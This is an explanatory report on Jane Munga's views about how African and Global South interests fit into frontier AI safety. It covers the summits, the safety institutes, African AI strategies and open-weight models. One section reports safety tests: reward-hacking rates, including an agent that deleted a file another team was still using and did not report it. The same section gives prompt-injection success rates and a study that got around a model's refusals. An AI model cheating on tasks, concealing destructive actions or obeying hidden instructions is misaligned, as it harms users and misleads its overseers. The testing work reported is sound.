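# Jane Munga on the place of African and Global South interests in frontier AI safety

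## Who is Jane Munga, and which safety efforts are at issue?

Jane Munga is a fellow in the Africa Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, where she works on technology policy. She has also been a senior adviser to both editions of the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the science on what advanced AI systems can do and what harm they could cause. Her own work is mostly on African development, while the report deals mostly with the dangers of a technology built by a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. There is no settled view in AI governance of how those two concerns fit together or how much say African countries have in the matter.

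"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Global South" is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. "AI safety" is work to prevent serious harm from AI, but people disagree about which harms it covers. Some apply the term mainly to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued in February 2026 that it should also cover bias, disinformation and damage to water and the environment, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

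### Munga's career and writings

Before joining Carnegie, Munga advised the Kenyan government from the Office of the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for Information Communication and Technology, according to her author page, Just Security's *Jane Munga*. Her biography, Carnegie Endowment's *Jane Munga*, adds that she worked on national and regional digital policy there. She holds a doctorate in political science from the University of Alabama. At Carnegie she leads the Africa Technology Policy Tracker, which collects the continent's digital-economy laws, policies and regulations. She also sits on an international advisory body on the resilience of submarine cables, which carry internet traffic between continents. She came to AI from work on digital policy and infrastructure, while most of her fellow advisers on the safety report are computer scientists.

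Munga does not seem to have written an article devoted to the safety summits or safety institutes. Readers have to piece together her view of them from *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Carnegie, 2026) and other pieces on African AI policy, cooperation among developing countries and the UN's AI bodies.

### The summits, and who signed what

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was the first in the series. Britain invited 30 countries. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as the list of nominees in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows. The summit's declaration stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" (quoted by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second International AI Safety Report). It named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and acknowledged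 wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

The agenda changed along with the names. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw links safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls fair access to data and compute (the chips and data centers that AI runs on) essential. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission was blunter at a session in New Delhi. He said the "primary objective is to ensure diffusion of AI", meaning its spread into actual use, and that safety is a condition on how that happens. He also said the companies at the summit had committed to sharing data on how people use their models and to developing benchmarks of how well the models perform in many languages.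 Someone worried about biological weapons could fairly call this a change of subject, but someone running a clinic in Malawi might disagree, because a benchmark in the local language would reveal that a model misunderstands a patient.

Attendance grew too. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's digital technology office told the same session that around 30 countries had signed the declaration at Seoul, that Paris had drawn more than 60 and that over 100 were engaging in New Delhi. The upward trend is clear enough, though the figures don't all measure the same thing, since engaging with a summit takes less commitment than signing a text.

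Against this stands a much-repeated figure: 118 countries outside the main discussions of AI governance. It comes from UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the UN formed in October 2023. The group took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted which of the 193 member states were party to each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
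- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the Western group had joined at least one.

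The count is accurate, but it supports weaker conclusions than people draw from it. The sample includes a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could score seven out of seven, and all of them did. The sample leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and countries get no credit for what the African Union signs. The count also treats a state that signed the Bletchley Declaration and then took no further part as included, although endorsements are a poor guide to whether a state has influence or lacks it.

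The wording has become stronger with repetition. IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, which summarizes the UN's press release, describes the 118 countries as "missing altogether". By July 2026, a co-chair of a UN session in Geneva was describing them as "not meaningfully engaged" in the principal discussions and crediting the number to a new scientific assessment, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. Yet that session was part of the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The figure is good evidence of who had signed what by mid-2024, but it is now out of date, at least as a measure of who attends the discussions.

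### The safety institutes and Kenya's place among them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Several governments set one up after Bletchley. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of these institutes at the Seoul summit, and its members arranged to meet for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. Thigo represented Kenya at that meeting. In *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, the national broadcaster, KBC, called the country the network's first and only African member. The network's founding text, published by the Government of Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, refers to sharing the benefits of AI "amongst countries at all stages of development".

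The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe this as the latest of several similar changes. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST (2026), the American center will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

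The network's work is technical. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a July 2026 post by AISI, the British institute, describes the network's first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators. The document covers how to choose a benchmark, make results from different testers comparable, and draw out a model's full ability before scoring it. The post lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

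That list can be used to check a remark by Thigo that has been reported in more than one form. At the New Delhi session he complained that the safety conversation had always excluded the Global South, and added, "we're the only member of the international network of AI safety institutes". This is literally wrong, but he plainly meant the only member from the Global South, which is how Digital Watch summarises it. Kenya is the only African member. It is also the only one from the Global South, unless one counts Singapore, which belongs to the Group of 77 developing countries at the UN but is among the richest states in the world. India, which hosted the summit where he spoke, is not on the list.

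Besides membership, Thigo pointed out that researchers in the global majority, his term for most of the world's population, lack compute and test models from the outside, without the access needed for serious evaluation. He also objected that a handful of institutions decide which risks get measured and what counts as safe performance. Adding seats to the network would not by itself fix these problems. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the session that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own institute in the near term, so they could not apply with one.

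### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared scientific assessment, the effort in which Munga has a formal role. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

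A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. A consolidated draft then went to three sets of reviewers: a panel of experts nominated by over 30 governments and international organisations, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers had full discretion over the content and used the comments "where appropriate". The chair has ultimate responsibility for the content. Senior advisers therefore comment on a nearly complete draft and have no veto.

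Munga was one of 24 senior advisers in 2026. None of the 24 lists an African institution as an affiliation, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated members of the expert panel. The outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute and two technology companies, Rwanda's Digital Umuganda and Kenya's Qhala.

Carnegie's website presents the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under the byline of Scott Singer and Jane Munga (2026), as if the two had written it. Singer, a Carnegie colleague who works on AI in China, was one of two dozen people in the writing group. The byline reflects Carnegie's contribution to a collective work. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, so its findings and omissions can't be attributed to Munga.

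One of those omissions directly concerns Africa. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already had a section on a "global AI divide". Bengio's 2025 edition kept the subject under the name "global AI R&D divide" and classed it as a systemic risk, along with labour markets, market concentration and privacy.

The reasoning there is that poorer countries become dependent on others for AI, and it starts with the cost of chips. A top chip cost $20,000 to $30,000 in late 2024, and training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of them. Ten thousand chips at $25,000 each cost $250 million, not counting buildings or electricity. Most universities and companies in poorer countries cannot spend that, so their researchers build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from countries with strong digital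 infrastructure. These models were trained on little text in many non-Western languages and are less accurate in them. Talented people move to where the industry already is, and the work sent to poorer countries is often "ghost work", the poorly protected labour of labelling data and screening graphic content.

On remedies, the 2025 edition finds no evidence that training programmes lead to significant new models, and it leaves open whether new data centers in poorer countries would attract talent or sit unused for lack of it. It mentions a $1 billion Microsoft initiative in Kenya and judges that such investments will widen access to compute but do little to close the divide.

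The 2026 edition drops the section and keeps only two systemic risks, to labour markets and to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but not the R&D divide, as examples of topics that the first edition covered and the second does not.

Much of the underlying evidence still appears elsewhere in the text, and some of it is more precise than before. AI adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half the population in some countries. In one study the report cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Models also recall facts less accurately for lower-income countries, and the benchmarks that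 might reveal such gaps are mostly in English. But the report now presents this evidence under current capabilities and their limits, or under adoption trends. A minister who reads only the chapter on risks will learn about job losses and overreliance on chatbots but won't see the Ethiopian result.

Bengio and colleagues describe the narrower scope as a way to divide the work with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence for all member states. The panel has taken up the subject, and one of its members told the Geneva session in July 2026 that developing countries rely on systems they cannot inspect, audit or adapt to their own cultures.

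## What does she say African countries want from AI, and where does safety come in?

The closest thing to a list of African governments' aims for AI is *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (2025), which Munga wrote with Sylvester Quansah, a former Carnegie research analyst. It draws on the AI strategies and policies in Carnegie's Africa Technology Policy Tracker and on what people said at a ministerial dialogue in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. Carnegie held the dialogue alongside a continental AI summit with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development.

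They counted fifteen national documents (twelve strategies and three policies) and two continental ones, the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 and Smart Africa's AI Blueprint. They concede that African governments don't distinguish between strategies and policies, though in principle a strategy is a road map and a policy contains more specific rules. Most of the documents were new. Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia published theirs in 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia followed in the first quarter of 2025.

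The count of fifteen dates from September 2025 and has probably risen since, because Lesotho and Tanzania had already released drafts. Fifteen is only about a quarter of the African Union's 55 members. By comparison, 49 countries have endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of the Kigali summit.

Governments most often want AI for agriculture, public administration and health. The African Union lists agriculture, health, education and climate change. Kenya chose priorities that matched the government's existing economic program, while Egypt considered how mature the technology was, what it would do for society and whether the investment would pay off.

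The documents also list what a country needs before it can build or use AI, which Munga and Quansah call "enablers". Governance and talent appear in all of them, followed by data, research and digital infrastructure. The Africa Declaration lists seven similar ones: talent, data, infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and cooperation between institutions. In these lists, governance is something a country has to build up, like data and engineers, whereas much of the talk of governance at the safety summits was about restraining the companies that make the most powerful models.

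### Safety at the Kigali dialogue

Participants in Kigali raised four governance issues: harmonizing rules across the region, safety, sovereign AI, and conditions that help innovation. Munga and Quansah devote three sentences to safety. Participants wanted governance to make AI development safe, inclusive and responsible, through subsidiary legislation and the involvement of several sectors. They also wanted the African Union to set regional standards. Munga and Quansah record no discussion of AI-assisted weapons or of people losing control of AI systems.

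Participants used much stronger language about sovereignty, meaning local models supported by local computing and data. One unnamed participant said that AI's "creation and governance must be recast as a matter of sovereignty". Another said that Africans were "done with letting the world dictate the terms of an AI race". Suggestions for different goals included local models that serve African populations better than imported ones, and AI that needs less energy and less advanced chips.

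These are the views of people in one room, and Munga and Quansah present them as such, though they plainly share the ambition in their conclusion. Ministers at a summit held to promote AI will tend to talk about opportunity, which may partly explain why safety took up so little space. How little also depends on how safety is defined. Participants blamed the lack of African data for bias in AI systems, and they worried that foreign companies own much of the continent's data. The study puts both complaints under "data". Under the broad definition of safety that Philip Thigo defended in New Delhi, at least bias would count as a safety problem, and safety would look much less marginal.

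### Five issues, with risks and harms the fifth

Ten months later, in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) set out her own priorities, naming five issues that a new UN-backed commission on AI should address.

Munga starts with the gap in access to AI. By her figures, Africa has under 1% of the world's data center capacity, and only 5% of its AI talent can get the compute they need. The International Telecommunication Union says 36% of Africans use the internet, and the World Bank estimates that 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. Munga treats connectivity and electricity as preconditions for everything else.

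The 5% figure is a better measure of access than the data center share, because a developer in Lagos can in principle rent chips in Frankfurt, though this is often hard in practice. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) lists among the barriers payment systems that don't match those of cloud providers, volatile exchange rates, and a shortage of high-performance computers. New data centers would leave some of these problems in place. The paper also blames strict data sovereignty laws for fragmenting collaboration within the region. This is awkward for the Kigali agenda, because participants there wanted both sovereignty over data and easier movement of data across African borders.

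The second of Munga's five issues is money. She cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short on infrastructure finance every year, and notes that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund announced in Kigali has yet to take off. On governance, she sees countries starting to move from strategies to binding law, with Nigeria among the first to draft an AI statute. Her fourth issue is support for practical uses of AI, the only one she describes as urgently needed. She connects it to youth unemployment and the protests that have come with it, and wants young Africans to build AI applications as well as use them.

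Risks and harms are the fifth issue. The risks she names are:

- disruption of labour markets
- AI advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it
- AI development concentrated in a handful of countries
- dependence on models that leave out African languages and don't reflect African realities

She also lists harms that are already happening: the exploitation of data annotators and other AI workers, governments using technology to track down their critics, and cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

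Munga doesn't call the order of the list a ranking, and it would be unfair to read it as one. The list overlaps with the safety summits' concerns about cybersecurity and the difficulty of measuring and governing fast-moving systems, but it doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. Munga also worries that diffusion, her own main goal, may reproduce the concentration it is meant to fix, because it relies on the same companies and infrastructure. For example, a country could have AI in every clinic and still depend on one foreign supplier for all of it.

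### The race for diffusion

Much then depends on what kind of AI spreads, and on what terms. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) argues that Washington is fixed on the frontier race to build the most advanced model and is neglecting a second race that decides whose models the world uses. She cites Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who made the same distinction when he told the US Senate in 2025 that America had to win both races.

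She ties this second race to a difference in how companies release models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output. Most leading American models have closed weights, so customers pay to use them on the developer's servers, and the developer decides how far anyone can customize them. Chinese labs more often publish the weights, so users can run the models on their own machines without paying for each use.

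Munga also mistakenly writes that users can run an open-weight model "with its full training data". Developers usually don't release the training data. A team in Kampala can retrain such a model but often can't find out how much text in Ugandan languages went into it.

Her evidence for the shift toward Chinese models comes from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. It hosts more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that other people have made. Google, an American company, is second with 83,000 for its models. These figures are worldwide, so they show little about Africa in particular. They also count models rather than users, so a student's abandoned experiment counts the same as a system that a ministry relies on.

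The Ugandan example is better evidence. The developer of Sunflower, a multilingual language model, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and then used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, need less compute to run and fit on a phone. Developers can train them for speech as well as text, which matters where fewer people can read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would take a competitive American product. One case can't prove that for a continent, but it shows a developer moving from a Chinese model to an American one for practical reasons.

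Munga addresses her argument to Washington, as she did five months earlier in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026). There she argued that the United States needs strategic relationships with African markets, starting with Kenya, to carry out its AI agenda. That is a sensible way to persuade American officials, but the speakers in Kigali wanted more than a choice between two foreign suppliers.

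Others think openly released models offer more than that. ICTworks, a site on technology in development work, published an argument that splits control over AI into layers: whose data trains a model, which languages it handles, who evaluates it, where it runs and who can switch it off. On this view, African countries can't realistically own the training of frontier models this decade, but most of the other layers are cheap by comparison. A small model downloaded to a health worker's phone in Malawi keeps working whatever the US government decides.

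This could plausibly happen. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* cites the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which introduced global licensing requirements for AI technology. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped it four months later, so a developer planning a three-year project could not have relied on either policy.

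Cost is the other attraction. Panelists from the African Union, its development agency NEPAD, the German aid agency GIZ and Meta agreed that free tools let entrepreneurs use AI they could not otherwise afford, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa’s Digital Economy* (2025). Meta has an interest in this view because it distributes the Llama models.

### How safe are open-weight models?

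African readers saw the case against open models in December 2026, when the news site iAfrica published *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In it, Whitehead (2026) reported on a new set of safety tests, under a headline that described open models as "faring worst".

The tests are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs new models through 17 benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. It has published reports on 78 models. The benchmarks cover what it calls catastrophic risks (chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control) and general ones such as data protection and bias. The tracker's front page doesn't compare open and closed models overall, so the claim must be based on particular tests.

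One of those measures reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

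| Model | Weights | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8% |

The two worst performers on this test are closed models, so it is wrong to say that open-weight models fare worst. The best open-weight model also scores within the range of Google's Gemini 4 family. Only four of the 20 models have open weights, and the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). Who developed a model seems to matter at least as much as how it was released. Still, no open-weight model comes close to the best closed ones, so a hospital that uses an open-weight model to run its appointments gives up some reliability.

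Some open models did worse in other tests. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Faisal reports a 94.3% success rate against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in a test with 15 attempts. In Gray Swan's public attack competition in November 2026, the same model was the easiest of 24 to break. Attacks on it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

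*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from a separate monitoring project, reports a milder finding. Open and closed models score about the same on safety, except on biological risks, where open models score notably lower. That exception is serious because a safeguard against biological misuse protects everyone, not only the people using the model.

Developers can point to the safeguards they build into a model before releasing it, but users can sometimes bypass them. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that this open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. However, they could get around its refusals on up to 99.4% of requests.

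OpenAI took a different approach before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how far a malicious user could take it. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This test is more demanding than counting refusals because it assumes that an attacker will remove the safeguards. But the result applies to only one model from 2025, and each stronger release needs a new test.

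### Where access and safety conflict

The conflict is real. Open weights are attractive because nobody abroad can switch off the model on the health worker's phone, but for the same reason, nobody can recall the copy on an attacker's laptop or force a security fix onto it.

It is sharpest for the most capable models, because those would give an attacker the most help. The Ugandan developer in Munga's example wanted a small, cheap model that could handle speech, and had little use for one that excels at hacking. Governments could restrict the release of the most dangerous open-weight models without affecting most of what she describes, at least until small models become as capable as today's large ones.

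For some hazards, there is little conflict between safety and what African countries want from AI. If an AI agent in a Nairobi clinic deletes records or obeys instructions hidden in an email, the clinic and its patients suffer first, so a health ministry has its own reasons to care about reward hacking and prompt injection, whatever it thinks of the summits.

Restricting access can also make African countries less safe. OpenAI limits GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized cybersecurity model, to vetted organizations in an access program. The newsletter post *Access to what on whose terms* finds no African firm among the published participants, which include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. Serianu, a Nairobi company that maps cyber threats across the continent, is not on the list. There are good reasons to vet the users of such a tool, but Kenya still faces attacks when its defenders lack access. Admitting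 qualified African firms would help them defend against attacks while keeping the vetting in place.

Open weights could also help with testing. Thigo complained in New Delhi that researchers in most of the world have to examine models from the outside. Anyone with the weights can examine a model from the inside and check how it behaves in Luganda or Hausa after local developers have modified it. Modified versions need their own tests because Gray Swan's score for the original model may not hold for them. This testing takes compute, however, and by Munga's figures 95% of Africa's AI talent can't get enough.

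## How would she give African countries a fuller part?

Munga's most direct case for inclusion is *From the margins to the center*, a World Bank blog post she wrote with her Carnegie colleague Aubra Anthony and the Bank's Sharmista Appaya. It is about a meeting of African ministers, executives and academics held alongside the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024.

One participant said that AI safety in Africa "may not foreground frontier models as much as in the West", because countries don't start from equal positions in AI. Another said that inclusion means "having the ability to shape the direction of AI", not just being invited to join the conversation. It is hard to give frontier models less attention and still shape AI's direction, because the companies that build those models set much of it. A government that wants this influence has to take an interest in frontier models, even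 if its own priorities lie elsewhere.

The post's practical advice is a checklist. South Korea had summed up what a country needs as the "ABCDE's of AI": algorithms, a business case, compute and communication, data, and electricity. A participant pointed out that F, for funding, was missing, and the three authors call for an "ABCDE+F" framework. The items depend on one another. A startup in Nairobi with a good algorithm and a paying customer still cannot succeed if it has no hospital records to train on or no funding for chips.

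None of the framework's six letters stands for a vote, a seat or a right to test somebody else's model. There is still a case for starting with capacity. As one participant put it, "We can't regulate what we don't know." But starting there makes the framework a plan for access, in the hope that influence will follow.

### Cooperation among developing countries

*South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), published just before the New Delhi summit, looks at what developing countries can do for one another. Lakshmee Sharma is a research analyst at Carnegie. "South-South cooperation" is the usual name for technical, financial and policy cooperation among developing countries.

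Cooperation among Global South countries has a mixed record. From the 1970s, Brazil shared farming techniques from the Cerrado, its tropical savanna, with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Productivity rose in some regions, but the techniques didn't always suit African conditions and sometimes degraded soil and strained water supplies. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then adapted the techniques to use less water. India later linked its universities and hospitals to African ones through the Pan-African e-Network, which suffered from delays and confusion over who was responsible for what. Sharma and Munga expect such problems to matter even more with AI because the technology changes so fast.

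They recommend three things:

- **Build on programs that already exist.** The nearest opportunity, in their view, is to connect India's national AI program with the Africa AI Council, an advisory body that came out of the Kigali summit.
- **Create lasting places to work together.** Working groups would each take on one bottleneck, such as compute or multilingual data. The groups would have deadlines and would have to produce something usable, such as shared guidance on buying chips, while the links between institutions would continue.
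- **Pool finance.** Governments would commit their own money first, because otherwise cooperation could deepen their dependence on outsiders.

Sharma and Munga cite LatAm-GPT as an example of how to share data. More than thirty institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean have contributed to its dataset of over 8 terabytes. The institutions keep control of their data and license it only for defined uses, such as training and evaluating language models. African institutions that did the same would have a real say over one input to AI, though only for data that companies haven't already scraped from the web.

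The working group on governance is the closest of these ideas to safety work. Regulators from several developing countries would jointly test rules in sandboxes, supervised trials where a company can try out a product before the full rules apply. The rules would be "risk-based", so a tool that diagnoses patients would face stricter rules than one that sorts mail. Health regulators in Kenya and Brazil, for example, would get further than they would with another joint declaration if they tested the same error-reporting rule on the same diagnostic tool, compared the results, and then accepted each other's findings.

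Such a trial could show how a product fails in a Kenyan clinic, which a laboratory test in London might miss. It would show much less about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Sharma and Munga also describe the group in only one sentence, without specifying a host, members or budget.

Some cooperation of this kind has already begun. Techweez (2026) reported that India, Italy and Kenya signed a partnership at the New Delhi summit to produce 15 AI applications by the end of 2026, as part of a goal of 100 across Africa. Its priorities are farming, health care, education and financial inclusion. The partnership is about using AI, and it could meet its target without changing how frontier developers behave.

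### Sharing chips in India and southern Africa

Sharma and Munga's most detailed example is the IndiaAI Mission, which gives startups and researchers access to about 18,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Private companies compete for contracts to supply and run the chips. The government pays part of the bill and decides who gets access and at what price.

The subsidy covers up to 40% of computing costs for startups, researchers and universities, so an Indian startup that needs $100,000 worth of computing might pay $60,000. The subsidy is 100% for a startup building a foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. In return, the government takes a stake of roughly 2% to 4% in the companies it helps, so taxpayers gain a little if one of them succeeds.

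This arrangement saves the Indian government from buying the chips, which would cost $450 million if all 18,000 were top-end chips at $25,000 each. The suppliers pay for them instead, and the government spends public money to influence who uses them.

Most African governments can't copy this. India has a large public budget, many engineers, and a market big enough to give it bargaining power with chip suppliers. A small country might offer the same contract and attract no bidders. Sharma and Munga think African countries could still separate ownership from control over access, perhaps with several of them pooling their demand.

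South Africa offers another route. Its publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing serves South African universities and researchers across the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, so a Zambian university can use the machines without Zambia having to build a supercomputer.

But the country hosting a shared center may put its own priorities first when there is a queue, so smaller users would need agreed rules on who gets time. Public ownership doesn't end dependence on foreign companies either. Brazil's government owns the Santos Dumont supercomputer, but Nvidia and the French company Eviden supply its advanced chips and technical support.

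### From UN findings to practical responses

Munga sees another opening in the AI for Good Global Commission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched it in July 2026. The commission has forty members from governments, companies and international organizations. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair, and the members include an African Union commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Munga says Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the commission.

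Munga wants the Commission to work with the UN scientific panel and develop practical responses to its annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, these reports must not prescribe policy. If the panel finds that medical chatbots make more mistakes in Hausa than in English, it can report this but can't tell health ministries what to do. The resolution also encourages UN agencies, including the ITU, to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build capacity. For the chatbots, one response from the Commission might be a standard purchasing contract that requires suppliers to test in local languages.

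Munga's own example, the Broadband Commission, gives reason for caution about the new body modeled on it. "Elevating an issue is not the same as closing a gap," she writes. The commission produced fifteen reports and more than seventy recommendations in fifteen years, and it helped start Giga, a project to connect schools to the internet. But when the commission ended in 2025, it had missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online.

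The new Commission could easily repeat this. She lists its tools as convening, examining and advocating, none of which compels a company or a government to act. African ministers would have a large say in its agenda, but their influence over a frontier developer would depend on persuasion, or on governments writing the Commission's advice into contracts and law.

### A technology deal between Kenya and the United States

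Munga's fullest proposal is for the United States to offer Kenya a Technology Prosperity Deal, a nonbinding memorandum that promotes American AI exports, joint research and common technical standards. By June 2026 the United States had signed these deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, but not with any African country.

Munga suggests seven areas for the Kenyan version:

- computing infrastructure and connectivity
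- governance and regulation
- skills, research and innovation
- commercial diplomacy
- finance
- regional and multilateral strategy
- exchanges and travel

Some of the details would meet needs that African governments have already named. Kenyan universities would gain access to an American program that gives researchers computing time, and the two countries would work together on local language models. They would also cooperate on labor standards for people who label data, which is one of her few proposals for cooperation that directly address a harm on her list.

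Munga's plan for standards comes closest to frontier safety. She wants the Kenya Bureau of Standards to collaborate with the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. Kenya and the United States are both in the international network of AI institutes, so this would extend an existing relationship.

She misses an opportunity by not proposing joint testing of models, shared test results or early access to unreleased systems. The British deal sets a precedent for going further by committing both sides to use their expertise in metrology, the science of measurement, which makes up much of the work of the network of institutes. A similar clause for Kenya could cover how to test an AI agent that takes instructions in Swahili.

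It is also unclear how much Kenya could change. Munga wants the partnership to "expand U.S. AI technologies and governance frameworks across East Africa", which would make Kenya a channel for American rules. She also wants fewer regulatory constraints on cross-border digital services, which could clash with the demands for control over data that she heard in Kigali. She recognizes the danger and says partnerships should build local abilities without creating new dependencies or locking countries into one supplier's technology. But the draft framework gives Kenya no way to object to a standard it thinks is wrong.

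The other weakness is political. Munga points out that Washington paused its deal with Britain during a wider trade dispute, and Kenya has little reason to expect gentler treatment. In her summary of the proposal, *A U.S.–Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal*, Munga (2026) advises the two governments to set up a working group immediately after signing, name an agency responsible for each area, and keep the deal separate from unrelated disputes. The first two steps are practical, but a nonbinding memorandum cannot guarantee that separation.

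Less than a week before the full proposal appeared, Munga (2026) criticized Washington's approach in *The Bigger Problem with the U.S.-Kenya Ebola Deal*. She argued that a transactional foreign policy was making the United States indistinguishable from China, with consequences for African agency. The two positions are compatible if the technology deal is as reciprocal as she hopes, but her criticism is also a good reason to doubt that it would be.

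Whitehead's *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Kenyan officials met a delegation from the US embassy and the American Chamber of Commerce in Nairobi in July. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya, US boost digital cooperation* lists investment, data governance and responsible AI among the subjects. The two sides were still exploring what they might do together.

### What happened to the fund and the Council

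Several of these proposals rely on two institutions that African leaders announced around the Kigali summit in April 2025. One is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Sharma and Munga describe it as an emerging vehicle for pooling money and paying for shared infrastructure. But a month before they wrote, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported that the fund existed largely on paper, with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising money. The fund was still not under way by July.

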